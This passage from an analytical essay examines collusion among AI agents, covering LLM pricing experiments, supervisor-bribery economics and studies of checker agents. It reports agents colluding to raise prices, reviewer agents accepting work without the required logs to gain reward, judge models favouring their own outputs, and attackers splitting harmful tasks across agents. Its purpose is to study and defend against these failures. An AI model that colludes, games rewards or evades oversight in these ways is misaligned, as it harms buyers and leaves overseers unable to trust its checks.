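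Critics are also less effective if people ignore a lone objection. Ten independent critics fail with probability 0.35 if people act on any objection, but 0.74 if people act only on two or more.

Calling one critic a security expert and another a performance expert doesn't make them independent. If both run on the same model and read the same summary of the code, an error in the summary can mislead both. Giving them different models, separate sources of evidence or different tests removes some shared causes of error, although models trained on much the same text may still miss the same problems.

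### Sellers with different products

Repeated-game theory allows a more exact test, because it separates how much sellers gain by colluding from how patient they have to be to keep it up. Suppose two sellers have no costs, and seller 1's sales are

q₁ = 1 − p₁ + g p₂,

where p₁ is its own price and p₂ is its rival's. Seller 2's sales follow the same rule with the prices swapped. The number g measures how easily buyers switch. At 0 the rival's price makes no difference, and near 1 the products are close substitutes.

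If each seller maximises its own profit in a single round, both charge 1/(2 − g). If they maximise their joint profit, both charge 1/(2(1 − g)). With g = 0.5, these prices are 0.67 and 1, and colluding raises each seller's profit by 12.5%, from 0.444 to 0.5. A seller that cheats does best by charging 0.75, which earns it 0.5625 for one round. The patience threshold is therefore (0.5625 − 0.5) / (0.5625 − 0.444), or 0.529.

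| g | One-round price | Collusive price | Gain in profit from colluding | Patience threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.56 | 0.63 | 1.25% | 0.503 |
| 0.5 | 0.67 | 1.00 | 12.5% | 0.529 |
| 0.8 | 0.83 | 2.50 | 80% | 0.607 |
| 0.9 | 0.91 | 5.00 | 203% | 0.567 |

Making the products less alike greatly reduces the gain from colluding but has little effect on the threshold. The threshold even falls as g drops from 0.8 to 0.2. When buyers don't switch easily, a cheater wins few customers but also faces only mild punishment afterwards, so the temptation and the deterrent both shrink. In the last two rows, a cheater already takes all of its rival's customers, which limits the temptation and lowers the threshold again as g approaches 1.

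Economists found this pattern long ago. In *Duopoly Supergames with Product Differentiation* (1983), Raymond Deneckere showed that the threshold for collusion between price-setting sellers can rise and then fall as their products become more alike. Myong-Hun Chang modeled sellers along a street, as Hotelling had, in *The Effects of Product Differentiation on Collusive Pricing* (1991) and found that collusion was easier to sustain when they were further apart. Thomas Ross also challenged the common belief that similar products make cartels more stable in *Cartel Stability and Product Differentiation* (1992).

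Differences between products can still protect buyers, because sellers with little to gain may not bother to collude. If expected fines cost a colluding seller 2% of its normal profit, collusion would no longer be profitable at g = 0.2 but would still be profitable at g = 0.5.

### Sellers with different costs or information

Differences in cost are more of an obstacle. Suppose two sellers offer the same product to buyers who want 100 units and will pay up to 10 each. One seller's cost is 4 per unit and the other's is 6. If they compete, the lower-cost seller charges just under 6, sells everything and earns about 200. If they collude at a price of 10 and split the sales equally, the lower-cost seller earns 300, but it could earn nearly 600 for one round by undercutting slightly. Its threshold is (600 − 300) / (600 − 200), or 0.75. With equal costs, both thresholds would be 0.5.

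The lower-cost seller is harder to keep in the cartel because it still earns a profit after the cartel collapses. The other seller can reduce this problem by letting it have 60% of the sales, which brings both sellers' thresholds to 0.6. Uneven costs therefore make this cartel harder to sustain, but still possible. In the two-good market described earlier, uneven costs also gave the firms a natural way to divide the goods.

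Poor information also raises the threshold. Keppo and colleagues analysed sellers who might fail to notice a rival's breach. If the rival notices with probability ρ, and never raises a false alarm, the condition for collusion becomes

δ ≥ (D − C) / (D − C + ρ(C − N)).

In the earlier example with whole-number prices (C = 120, D = 180, N = 30), the threshold rises from 0.4 to 0.57 if the rival notices only half of all breaches, and to 0.87 if it notices one in ten. But the example uses a weight of 0.95, so the sellers could still collude even if each noticed only about 4% of breaches.

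This makes partial secrecy a weak defence against patient agents. *Mitigating Retaliatory Algorithmic Collusion in Repeated Games* (2026) cites experiments that support this conclusion, in which imperfect monitoring only modestly weakened collusion between learning programs. Drexler's version is stricter because it also removes the later rounds in which an agent could punish a breach.

### Same model, different goals or information

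Keppo and colleagues tested several differences between language-model sellers. Most of their agents ran on one 32-billion-parameter DeepSeek model. They ran each combination ten times for up to 1,000 rounds, stopping early if the sellers' prices stayed within 5% of each other for 100 rounds. The table's last column shows how far prices moved from the benchmark of 1.47 toward the monopoly price of 1.93.

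| Pair of sellers | Average price | Distance to monopoly price |
|---|---|---|
| Both patient | 1.80 | 73% |
| Both patient, one on a smaller model | 1.78 | 67% |
| One patient, one concerned only with the current round | 1.62 | 32% |
| One able to see its rival's past prices, one not | 1.58 | 23% |
| Both concerned only with the current round | 1.47 | 0% |

Keppo and colleagues conclude that differences in patience and information disrupt collusion. Prices did fall, but the experiment doesn't show that the difference in patience caused this, because replacing a patient agent with an impatient one also lowers the pair's average patience. The mixed pair's price was 1.62, close to the midpoint of 1.64 between the prices of the two pairs of identical agents, so averaging the two agents' habits would give almost the same result. A fair test would compare the mixed pair with two moderately patient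 agents.

The information test has the same weakness. Keppo and colleagues removed one agent's access to its rival's past prices but didn't test a pair in which both agents lacked that access. Such a pair might have set prices as low or lower.

In repeats of these tests with GPT-5 mini, run five times per combination, two patient agents charged 2.31 on average, well above the monopoly price. The price fell to 2.00 when one agent was impatient and to 2.09 when one had less information. Both buyers and sellers gained from the lower prices. By the market's demand formula, two sellers who both charge 2.31 earn about 48 between them for every 100 potential buyers. At 2.00 they earn about 67, nearly the most that any cartel could. The difference between the agents seems to have lowered a price that was too high even for a cartel, without restoring competition.

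The content of the instructions mattered more than whether they differed between agents. When Keppo and colleagues told both patient GPT-5 mini agents to avoid collusion, the price dropped to 1.04, just above cost. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues also banned collusion in their two-good market, but the ban had little effect. Agents' response to such an instruction may therefore depend on the model and the kind of collusion.

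### More sellers

The same team also varied the number of patient sellers. They report prices 22%, 36%, 11% and 3% above the competitive level for two, three, four and five sellers, but they use the two-seller competitive price as the benchmark for all four groups. The competitive price falls as sellers join, and the monopoly price rises because each new product attracts some extra buyers. The table shows both prices, recalculated from the demand formula, along with the patience threshold for holding the monopoly price.

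| Sellers | Benchmark price | Monopoly price | Price reached | Distance to monopoly price | Patience threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.47 | 1.93 | 1.80 | 73% | 0.39 |
| 3 | 1.37 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 100% | 0.49 |
| 4 | 1.33 | 2.05 | 1.63 | 42% | 0.56 |
| 5 | 1.31 | 2.10 | 1.51 | 26% | 0.62 |

Three sellers reached the full monopoly price. Four sellers took 542 rounds on average to settle, compared with 195 for two sellers, and five sellers never settled within 1,000 rounds. The figure for five sellers is the lowest price in the final round, so their average price was higher.

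Larger groups colluded less, as Drexler would expect, but the incentive to cheat doesn't explain the difference. The prompt gave future profits a weight of 0.95, far above every threshold in the table. Five sellers therefore had enough reason to keep to a high price if they could reach one, so they probably struggled to settle on one without messages. The sellers in Anthropic's pricing game, who had a private channel, agreed far sooner.

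### Different models, same prompt

Lee (2026), in *Who Leads and Who Collects*, tested mixed markets more thoroughly, using the same kind of market with four sellers and four inexpensive models: Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 nano and DeepSeek Flash. All sellers had the same prompt, which asked for the highest long-run profit, and none could send messages. Lee ran each of 11 model combinations 20 times, with 200 rounds per run: four combinations with a single model, six with two sellers on each of two models, and one with all four models.

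Lee's collusion index measures profits over the last 50 rounds on a scale where 0 is the benchmark and 1 is the monopoly level. When all agents ran the same model, the index was 0.79 for Claude, 0.72 for Gemini, 0.24 for DeepSeek and −0.15 for GPT. GPT's score was negative because its average price, 2.62, was so high that many buyers left the market, so the score doesn't indicate competition.

| Models in the market | Collusion index | Average for the same models separately | Consumer surplus (0 = monopoly, 1 = benchmark) |
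|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini and Claude | 0.92 | 0.76 | −0.01 |
| Gemini and DeepSeek | 0.73 | 0.48 | 0.32 |
| Claude and DeepSeek | 0.33 | 0.52 | 0.69 |
| Gemini and GPT | 0.35 | 0.29 | 0.15 |
| Claude and GPT | −0.04 | 0.32 | 0.85 |
| GPT and DeepSeek | −0.11 | 0.04 | 0.91 |
| All four | 0.02 | 0.40 | 0.94 |

Mixed markets averaged 0.31 and single-model markets 0.40, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Gemini and Claude colluded more successfully together than either did in single-model markets. The individual comparisons are uncertain. After Lee corrected for the number of comparisons, only the result for all four models stayed significant, and only on one of two tests.

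Even that result may be due more to GPT than to diversity. Only 11 of the 100 runs that included GPT settled on stable prices, compared with 102 of the 120 without it. Among the markets without GPT, the three mixed ones average 0.66 and the three single-model ones 0.58. Lee didn't test a market with Gemini, Claude and DeepSeek together, so we don't know whether three different models collude less when none of them is as erratic as GPT.

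Models differ so much in how they price that any test of mixing them needs this kind of baseline. *Faithful yet Collusive* (2026) covers nine model families in markets with two sellers. Claude Sonnet 4.5 charged more than the benchmark in over 98% of rounds, while Llama 3.1 8B often sold below cost under one of the two prompts. Swapping one for the other would change prices a lot even if diversity had no effect.

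Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues also compared three pairs of agents running the same model with three pairs running different models in the two-good market. According to Lee, they found broadly similar levels of collusion in both groups. Because their collusion rating ignores prices, this result is better evidence about whether agents divide the goods between them than about harm.

### Leaders and followers

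Differences between agents can even help them collude by giving them distinct roles. Keppo and colleagues paired a larger model with a smaller one and did not assign a leader. In the run they describe in detail, the larger model held its price fairly steady while the smaller one experimented and gradually learned to follow. The pair took more than twice as many rounds to settle as two identical agents did, but it reached nearly the same price.

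Something similar happened in Lee's markets. Gemini always opened at 3.00 and Claude at 2.50, both above the monopoly price of 2.05. Prices then fell for about 30 rounds and mostly stayed at the level they had reached, so a market that started high tended to stay high. With DeepSeek as its rival, Gemini settled at an average of 1.85 while DeepSeek charged 1.79. That six-cent difference shifted profit from Gemini to DeepSeek equal to more than a quarter of the gap between benchmark and monopoly profit. Economists have long described this kind of price leadership, in which the firm that keeps the price up earns less than rivals that charge slightly less.

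The threat of punishment doesn't seem to have held these prices up. When a rival undercut them after round 30, Gemini sellers lowered their own price in the next round only 22% of the time, and Claude sellers 18%. In four of the 20 Gemini-only runs, every seller kept its opening price of 3.00 and earned less than half of what it would have earned under competition. Some of what Lee counts as collusion may therefore be reluctance to change a price. Buyers pay the same either way, but a rival that kept undercutting such sellers could take advantage of them for a long time.

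### What the experiments leave out

Evidence from real markets is suggestive but hard to interpret. Stephanie Assad, Robert Clark and colleagues studied German petrol stations in a 2024 paper. Lee reports that where two stations competed locally, margins rose after both adopted pricing software but not when only one did. Keppo and colleagues read this as a sign that collusion may need similar algorithms. It could also mean that collusion needs two sellers who can both respond quickly, even if their software differs.

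None of these experiments separates the effect of agents' roles from the effect of their models. Lee changed the model and kept the prompt the same. Keppo and colleagues kept the model the same when they tested patience and information, but both agents still had the job of selling one product for profit. Garra came closer by adding an active entrant to a market with two language-model sellers, which pushed prices below the benchmark for such a market. But the entrant was also an additional competitor, so the result doesn't show how much its different role contributed.

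The pricing experiments also test Drexler's argument only partly, because their sellers interact repeatedly and most can see each other's prices, conditions he expects to help collusion. A direct test would have groups of copies of one model review the same flawed work. Some groups would get identical instructions, others different job titles, and others different evidence and rewards. The number of agents and the means of communication would be the same in every group.

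## Whether a separate checker prevents collusion

The most common way to split roles in a team of agents is to have one do the work and another approve it. Accountants call this segregation of duties. In a well-run office, different employees order goods, approve payments and keep the books, so an employee who wants to steal needs a partner.

The rule can't stop two people from colluding, though. The COSO framework, which many companies use to design such controls, lists collusion as one of their inherent limits. A checker helps only if it gains more by reporting a problem than by keeping quiet.

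### A supervisor who can hide what it finds

Jean Tirole's *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (1985) analyses three-level organisations, in which a supervisor watches a worker and reports to a principal, who owns the business. In its main example, the worker makes parts, some of them faulty. The supervisor tests a sample and counts the faulty ones, while the principal sees only that the parts arrived.

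If the supervisor and the worker can't make secret deals, the principal can pay the supervisor a fixed wage. The supervisor then has no reason to lie, and the principal can base the worker's pay on the supervisor's report.

This arrangement fails if the worker and supervisor can make secret deals. A worker who loses money for each reported fault will pay the supervisor to report fewer, and a supervisor on a fixed wage loses nothing by agreeing. Cutting the supervisor's pay when it reports faults makes things worse, because both then gain from a clean report. Tirole showed that the principal in this example would do better not to hire a supervisor. The result is extreme because the principal has no information about quality apart from the supervisor's report. If customers returned faulty parts, for example, the principal could tie the supervisor's pay to the returns.

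Tirole thought the hidden payments would mostly be favours rather than money. As evidence that such coalitions exist, he cited the sociologist Michel Crozier, who had found that foremen in French public enterprises usually sided with their workers. Long relationships make favours easier to trade, and Tirole thought this helped explain why organisations use outside consultants and move civil servants between posts.

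### What silence is worth

Later models, such as the one Jean-Jacques Laffont and Tirole published in 1991 on the capture of regulators, assume that part of every bribe's value is lost before it reaches the supervisor. The worker may give up more to provide a favour than it is worth to the supervisor, and keeping the exchange secret also takes resources.

Let S be what the worker loses if the supervisor reports a fault, and let k be the fraction of a bribe's cost that reaches the supervisor as a benefit. The worker will pay at most S, so the supervisor can gain at most kS from silence. Reporting is the better choice if the reward r for a report satisfies

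r > kS.

Suppose the worker earns 100 for a part that passes and 40 for one with a reported fault, so S is 60. If favours lose half their value in the transfer, k is 0.5 and the reward must exceed 30. A reward of 31 would be enough, and if one part in five is faulty, it would cost the principal an average of 6.20 per part. If each fault that reaches a customer costs 200, letting them all through would cost an average of 40 per part, so the reward is worth paying.

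| Fraction of the bribe that reaches the supervisor | The reward has to exceed |
|---|---|
| 1 | 60 |
| 0.5 | 30 |
| 0.1 | 6 |

The principal can also lower the required reward by reducing what the worker has at stake. If a faulty part earned the worker 70 instead of 40, S would be 30 and a reward just above 15 would be enough, but the worker would also have less reason to be careful. Tirole likewise concluded that the threat of collusion limits how strong the incentives in a hierarchy can be.

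Rewarding a supervisor for finding faults also gives it a reason to invent them. If it can do so, it will collect 31 for each invented fault, so the principal needs evidence it can check.

The fraction k may not be fixed either. In *A theory of supervision with endogenous transaction costs*, Faure-Grimaud, Laffont and Martimort present a model in which the cost of colluding depends on how much is at stake and how accurate the supervision is. A supervisor can also take a bribe for not looking at all. *Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency* (Bac and Kucuksenel, 2006) distinguishes this from a bribe for a false report. For example, an agent that approves code without opening the test log can truthfully report that it found no fault.

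### Dividing the inspection

In *Separation of Regulators Against Collusive Behavior*, Laffont and Martimort (1999) showed that splitting regulatory tasks among several self-interested regulators can make collusion cheaper to prevent, because each regulator has less discretion.

An invented example shows how partial information can have this effect. Suppose a part can fail on strength, finish or both. The first reported fault costs the worker 60, and a second costs it 20 more. An inspector that checks both and finds only one fault knows that its silence is worth 60 to the worker.

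When two inspectors check one property each, a strength inspector that finds a fault doesn't know whether its colleague has reported one too. If the colleague has, silence about strength is worth only 20 to the worker, who would refuse to pay more. The inspector can therefore demand at most 20 and be sure of getting it, which is worth 10 to the inspector after losses. This lowers the reward needed for an honest report from just above 30 to just above 10.

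This saving disappears if the inspector is willing to risk a refusal. It could demand nearly 60 and report the fault if the worker refuses. Deterring this again takes a reward of about 30. Laffont and Martimort therefore limit their result to "safe" offers, which the other side accepts whatever its circumstances. The inspectors also must not share information, which would be hard to ensure in a team of agents with a shared message board.

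### What could replace a bribe between AI agents

Most AI agents have no money to offer each other, but other things can have the same effect as a bribe.

One way a coder and a reviewer can collude is through reciprocal approval. If they swap jobs on the next task, the reviewer can be lenient now in return for leniency later. The patience threshold applies here because this is an exchange.

If the coder and reviewer both get credit for every approved task, the reviewer loses credit by rejecting bad work, even if the coder offers it nothing for approval. The designer's reward scheme already gives the reviewer a reason to collude. Sharing credit is less risky when something outside the team, such as a customer's own tests, decides whether the task succeeded.

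The two agents may also have the same disposition. A reviewer may pass faulty code because it would have written the same thing. Several studies have found that language models favour work like their own when they act as judges. In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (2024), Arjun Panickssery, Samuel Bowman and Shi Feng reported that the better a model was at recognising its own summaries, the more it preferred them. *Play Favorites* (Spiliopoulou and colleagues, 2025) compared nine judges with human raters and found that GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet overrated their own answers and those of other models in the same family. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel and colleagues, 2025) found that judges favour models similar to themselves.

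In these studies, judges scored individual answers, so the results can't show how often favouritism would let a fault through in a working team. Anderson recommends that monitors be different models from the agents they watch, ideally from different families, which he says is unusual in practice. He also doubts that adding another AI grader is enough when bad behaviour earns a high reward, because the agents then have a reason to learn to hide it.

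### Two agents that check each other

Xinrui Shi, Yanzhe Zhang and Diyi Yang tested AI agents that were both workers and checkers in *Emergent Collusion in Long-Horizon LLM Agent Interaction* (2026). *PROVE* (Luo, Fu and colleagues, 2026) reuses the experiment and describes it in detail.

Two agents work together for ten episodes. In each episode, each agent solves its own task, such as analysing code or extracting records, and the software keeps a log of everything the agent did. The agents then exchange messages and accept or reject each other's work. A rule lets an agent accept only if it has received its partner's complete log. But the messages can carry only about 1,000 characters in total, and a log usually has between 3,000 and 17,000, so an agent can follow the rule only by rejecting.

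The reward, however, favors accepting the work. Both agents get 10 points for each verdict that judges the work correctly. They also learn which verdicts were wrong and write private notes that they keep for later episodes. The model that Luo and colleagues studied most closely solved about 87% of its tasks. At that rate, the pair can expect 17.4 points per episode if both accept, 10 if only one does, and 2.6 if both reject.

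Shi and colleagues counted an episode as collusive if both agents accepted without the logs. Luo and colleagues report that this happened at least once in 93.6% of sequences across ten models. The Polish newspaper Rzeczpospolita reports in *Im dłużej i częściej agenty AI ze sobą kooperują, tym mocniej wykazują* that 66% of all rounds were collusive and that collusion became the norm in 79% of sequences.

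The newspaper describes three routes to collusion, each typical of a different model. Gemini 3.7 Flash agents openly agreed to accept each other's work in 90% of cases. With GPT-5.6 Luna, one agent usually accepted first and got the reward, and the other then followed, in 62.5% of cases. Two Claude Opus 4.6 agents most often reached the same conclusion separately, without discussing it, in 68% of cases.

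Luo and colleagues recalculated the results for ten of the 50 task sequences from the published records.

| Model | Episodes in which both agents accepted | Tasks solved correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 85% | 83.5% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 83% | 88.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 82% | 91.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 79% | 90.0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 72% | 88.5% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 68% | 88.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 56% | 82.0% |
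| GPT-5.6 Luna | 49% | 84.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 41% | 84.0% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 14% | 86.0% |

Luo and colleagues argue that more capable agents have a stronger incentive to collude, because the more often a partner is right, the more a reviewer loses by rejecting its work. This can't be the whole explanation, because Gemma 4 31B solved slightly more tasks than Gemini 3.7 Flash but colluded about a sixth as often.

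A stronger incentive to accept doesn't always produce more collusion either. Rzeczpospolita reports that when the researchers rewarded agents simply for accepting, collusion by Gemini 3.7 Flash fell from 72% to zero. According to the newspaper, this happened because the agents broke the rule only when they could justify it as a more accurate judgement of the work. That explanation is plausible, but a reward for acceptance alone may also have made the conflict with the rule more obvious.

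The experiment made honest checking impossible, so its high collusion rates don't predict how often a well-designed team would collude. An agent that followed the rule had to reject mostly correct work and then learn each time that it had been wrong. Collusion still did harm within the experiment. When Luo and colleagues ran Qwen3.6-27B themselves, 26 of 200 pieces of work were wrong, and the reviewers accepted 21 of them.

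### Would one-way checking remove the collusion?

In the experiment, each agent both gave and received approval. If one agent only worked and the other only checked, they couldn't trade favours. But in this experiment, accepting earns more reward than rejecting whatever the partner does. Accepting is right 87% of the time, so it earns an average of 8.7 points per verdict, compared with 1.3 for rejecting. An agent that goes back to rejecting immediately lowers its own reward, so the arrangement can last without patience or the threat of punishment.

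Luo and colleagues tested a similar setup by pairing an ordinary agent with one they had trained to withhold approval without a log. The ordinary agent still accepted without the log in 69% of its verdicts, compared with 72.5% when paired with another ordinary agent, so receiving approval in return wasn't necessary for it to accept.

Cahyono (2026), in *Sticky Collusion*, found a similar pattern in a shorter version of the experiment. Cahyono let pairs start colluding, stopped the reward, and replaced one agent with a fresh copy that had no memory of the earlier episodes. The fresh agents never accepted unverified work. The agents that stayed still accepted it in 73%, 99% and 56% of verdicts for the three models. Two of the three models accepted it less often than they had with their old partners, so the partner had some influence.

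Neither study tested an agent whose only job was to check. One-way checking would probably fail in this experiment if the checker still earned points for matching the right answer. But with one-way checking, a designer could change the checker's reward, for instance to reward examining the evidence, without changing the worker's.

### Breaking up a colluding pair

Cahyono saved the histories of 45 pairs, 15 for each of three models, at the point where the two agents had twice accepted each other's work without the logs. Each pair continued from that point under different conditions. The table shows the share of later episodes in which both agents accepted.

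| Change | GPT-6-Luna | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83% | 100% | 100% |
| Reward stops, and the agents know it | 56% | 100% | 97% |
| Unexplained 10-point penalty | 66% | 100% | 98% |
| Same penalty with a message naming the violation | 19% | 82% | 86% |
| Reward stops and both agents lose their memory | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The reward was needed to start the collusion, since pairs of agents that were never rewarded didn't collude. Once it had started, the agents' memories kept it going. The agents seem to have learned that a summary was good enough evidence, and taking away the reward didn't change that.

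Bringing in a model from another family usually didn't prevent collusion while the reward for accepting work continued. In 69 of 90 such runs, the pair was colluding again within five episodes. A model from another family may still judge the work better, but here it had the same reward for accepting it.

Making the rule possible to follow worked much better. Cahyono lifted the message limit, told the agents they could now send complete logs, and planted faults in one agent's work. The agents that had been colluding accepted only 2 of 135 faulty pieces.

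An organisation can wipe memories or change rewards only for agents it controls. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, note that a company loses this control when other organisations deploy their own agents in the same environment. A firm that uses its own agent to check a supplier's agent can demand evidence but can't alter what the supplier's agent remembers.

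### Rewarding evidence

One obvious remedy is to punish a checker when it approves bad work. Luo and colleagues worked out how large the punishment would have to be. Suppose a checker without evidence gets +1 for accepting correct work and −(1 + λ) for accepting incorrect work, where λ is the extra penalty. It gets −1 for rejecting correct work and +1 for rejecting incorrect work. If the work is correct with probability p, rejecting is the better choice only when

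λ > (4p − 2) / (1 − p).

| Share of work that is correct | Extra penalty needed |
|---|---|
| 60% | 1 |
| 80% | 6 |
| 87% | 11.4 |
| 95% | 36 |
| 99% | 196 |

The more reliable the worker, the larger the penalty needed to stop the checker from simply trusting it. Luo and colleagues therefore stopped rewarding correct verdicts made without evidence. In their training method, a checker that has the complete log gets +1 for a correct verdict and −1 for a wrong one. Without the log, it gets 0 for rejecting and −1 for accepting, so rejecting is the better choice however reliable the worker is. As in Tirole's factory, this works only if the principal can verify the evidence. Here, a program does so by checking whether the log arrived.

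Training Qwen3.6-27B on 192 interactions of six episodes each reduced the share of collusive episodes from 65% to 1% in a test on ten new sequences of ten episodes. The trained agents solved about as many of their own tasks as before. They still saw the feedback that their rejections had been wrong, but it rarely changed their next verdict.

The trained agents followed the rule about evidence more closely, but the training did much less to help them find faults. When messages were long enough to carry the logs, the untrained agents accepted 18 of 26 incorrect pieces of work (calculated from the published rates), and the trained agents accepted 15 of 28.

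This is far worse than the 2 in 135 that Cahyono found. The two studies used different models and mostly different tasks, and planted errors may be easier to spot than those a model makes on its own. Teams should therefore test a checker on both kinds.

### Coalitions inside a larger team

A reviewer and a coder are often part of a bigger group. In COLOSSEUM, Nakamura and colleagues gave two members of a cooperative team a private channel, without suggesting that they collude, and compared the team's results with and without it. They tested 19 models, ten times each.

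The researchers measured the agents' messages and actions separately. Another language model rated the messages for collusion from 0 to 5. For the actions, the researchers used the measure described earlier, which compares how far the pair and the other agents fell short of their best possible results.

The private channel raised the average rating of the messages by 0.51 points (95% confidence interval 0.35 to 0.71). It had no clear effect on the actions, where the pair's advantage rose by 0.31 (interval −0.52 to 1.19). The advantage rose in 11 of the 19 models, but we would expect an increase in about half of them by chance alone.

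Nakamura and colleagues call it "collusion on paper" when agents plan to collude but then choose actions that don't help them. In one test, they told two agents running Kimi K2 to favour each other. The pair gained little even when it could choose tasks first, although better choices were available. A checker that reads only messages could raise a false alarm over such a pair, or miss agents that help each other without discussing it.

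Nakamura and colleagues did find an effect on actions in one model, GPT-4.1 mini. When they repeated the test 50 times, the private channel increased the pair's advantage. They had picked this model because its earlier result was high, so they treat the finding as exploratory. The channel also gave the pair more room to communicate, so secrecy may not have been the cause.

The effect of an agent's permissions was clearer when the researchers told a group to collude. In the simulated hospital, they asked some groups to favour their own members without harming the hospital's overall result. Groups that included the agent in charge of shared supplies fell short of their best possible result by 0.02 to 0.08 on a scale from 0 to 1, while groups made up only of departments fell short by 0.20 to 0.32.

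An approver has similar power if it is the only agent that can release software. Separating its permissions from the coder's stops the coder from releasing bad work alone, but it also makes the approver the coder's most useful potential partner in collusion. Nakamura and colleagues recommend monitoring such roles more closely. They also found that auditing the private channel and checking agents' claims against shared records reduced collusion.

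### What a narrow role can't see

Giving each agent only part of the information can make collusion harder, as in the example with two inspectors. Drexler recommends it for this reason. But an agent that sees only a harmless part of a harmful job can't object to the job as a whole.

Anderson describes a case that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025, in which a hacking group used Claude agents in a spying campaign and divided the work so that each task looked harmless by itself. The agents didn't need to collude, because each could do its task properly without the information that would have given it a reason to refuse.

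The same can happen by accident. One agent may honestly confirm that a program runs, a second that it is fast, and a third that its code is tidy. They can still approve the wrong product if none of them has been told that the customer asked for something else.

At least one checker therefore needs to see both the original request and the finished product, as the Critic in the AgentForge software team does. This checker can catch problems that the others can't, but colluding agents would also gain more from its silence than from that of any narrower checker, so its reward and evidence need the most care.

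## What happens when one agent can copy another's function

An AI agent may lose its advantage in a role as soon as another agent receives the file needed to do the same job, whereas a human reviewer can keep a role for years because few other people know how to do the work.

### Ways to copy a function

An agent can take over another's function in several ways, and each leaves something behind.

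| Route | What the copying agent needs | What it may still lack |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | The text of the other agent's instructions | Notes and examples from earlier work |
| Skill file | The folder and a program that can load it | Steps that the file leaves out |
| Shared tool | Permission to use the tool | Control over the tool, since its owner can withdraw access |
| Training on outputs (distillation) | Many recorded answers and a model that someone can retrain | Abilities that the answers don't show |
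| Another instance | Access to the same model and computing time | The first instance's memory, permissions and track record |

Skill files exist largely so that agents can reuse them. *How Agent Skills Evolve* (2026) describes them as external files that give an agent a new ability without retraining. The survey *Dynamic Agent Skills* (2026) also counts pieces of code, workflow diagrams and small add-ons to a model's weights as reusable skills.

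Agent programs load such a file in two steps, according to *SkillBuffBench* (Dong, Wei and colleagues, 2026). At the start of a session, the model sees only the name and a short description of each installed skill. It then loads the full instructions if it decides that the skill fits the task. An agent can therefore have a copy of a skill and still fail to use it, or pick the wrong one from a large collection.

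Dong and colleagues also summarise SkillsBench, an earlier test with 87 tasks and 18 combinations of model and agent program. Skills that people chose for the task raised the average score by 16.6 percentage points but lowered scores on 13 tasks. Skills that the models wrote for themselves did not give the same benefit.

Copying a skill file to a weaker model often makes that model perform worse. Lan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Skill Transfer*, gave smaller models skill files that already worked for a larger one. In six of eight set-ups, the smaller model did worse with the file than without it. The larger model inspected its input and checked its results even where the file didn't mention these steps, but the smaller models often skipped them.

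Lan and colleagues then adapted the files. Their software compared the two models' work on up to 20 training tasks, looked for steps the smaller model had missed, done badly or done in the wrong order, and rewrote the file up to six times. It kept the version that did best on 30 other tasks. The table shows the percentage of test tasks solved in six of the eight set-ups.

| Smaller model and task | No skill | Copied skill | Adapted skill | Larger model, original skill |
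|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini, spreadsheets | 15.5 | 25.5 | 48.5 | 67.5 |
| GPT-5.4 mini, spreadsheets | 48.0 | 39.5 | 51.5 | 67.5 |
| GPT-4.1 mini, US Treasury documents | 17.1 | 8.6 | 18.6 | 57.1 |
| GPT-5.4 mini, US Treasury documents | 21.4 | 14.3 | 30.0 | 57.1 |
| GPT-5.4 mini, data analysis | 77.3 | 81.3 | 86.0 | 86.0 |
| Qwen3.5-2B, data analysis | 19.3 | 7.3 | 22.0 | 74.0 |

Adapting the file closed the whole gap in one case and very little of it in others. The Treasury documents test had only 70 tasks, and GPT-4.1 mini's gain over having no skill came from a single task. Lan and colleagues conclude that a better file can supply missing steps but not abilities the model lacks. Copying a skill file is therefore likely to work best between agents that run on the same model.

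Distillation, which trains one model on another's answers, can transfer more. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) that it trained smaller models on about 800,000 examples, most of them produced with the help of its reasoning model R1. One with 32 billion parameters solved 72.6% of the problems in a mathematics competition, while a model of the same size that DeepSeek trained by trial and error solved 47.0%. Copying can also be superficial. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), Arnav Gudibande and colleagues found that models trained on ChatGPT's answers picked up its style but improved little on tasks that those answers didn't cover.

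A new instance of a model has all the model's general abilities, but not what the first instance learned while working. The new copies in Cahyono's experiment lacked their predecessors' bad habits, and a new copy would also lack any useful notes unless someone passed them on.

Permissions, private data and reputation are also separate from ability, and they matter more when agents can easily copy each other's skills. A second agent may know how to approve a release, but it can't do so until the person in charge gives it access. An agent with a hospital's past records can find patterns that an equally able agent without them can't. Customers may prefer a reviewer with thousands of accepted reviews to a new one that runs on the same model.

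### A second copy of the better agent

In the earlier example of comparative advantage, agent A could write 10 units of code or 5 reviews in an hour, and agent B could write 4 of either. Each unit of code got one review, and the pair finished 6 units an hour.

Two copies of A, each coding and reviewing, finish 6.67, which is 11% more than A and B finish together. If both agents cost the same to run, the team does better with a second A in place of B.

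B can keep a role by being cheaper. Suppose A costs $10 an hour, so a unit of code from A costs $1 and a review costs $2. In an hour, B can write either 4 reviews or 4 units of code. The reviews would cost $8 from A and the code would cost $4, so B is the cheaper reviewer if it costs less than $8 an hour, but the cheaper coder only if it costs less than $4.

| B's running cost, if A costs $10 an hour | Cheapest arrangement when anyone can duplicate either agent |
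|---|---|
| Less than $4 | Copies of B code and review |
| Between $4 and $8 | Copies of A code, copies of B review |
| More than $8 | Copies of A code and review |

At $6 an hour for B, a finished unit costs $2.50 if A codes and B reviews, compared with $3 if copies of either agent do everything. Separate roles can therefore still save money when agents can be copied, but B's role now depends on its price rather than on A's limited time. If a company can run only one copy of A, perhaps because the provider limits use, A's time is scarce again and the original reason for giving B a role applies.

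### Entry and prices

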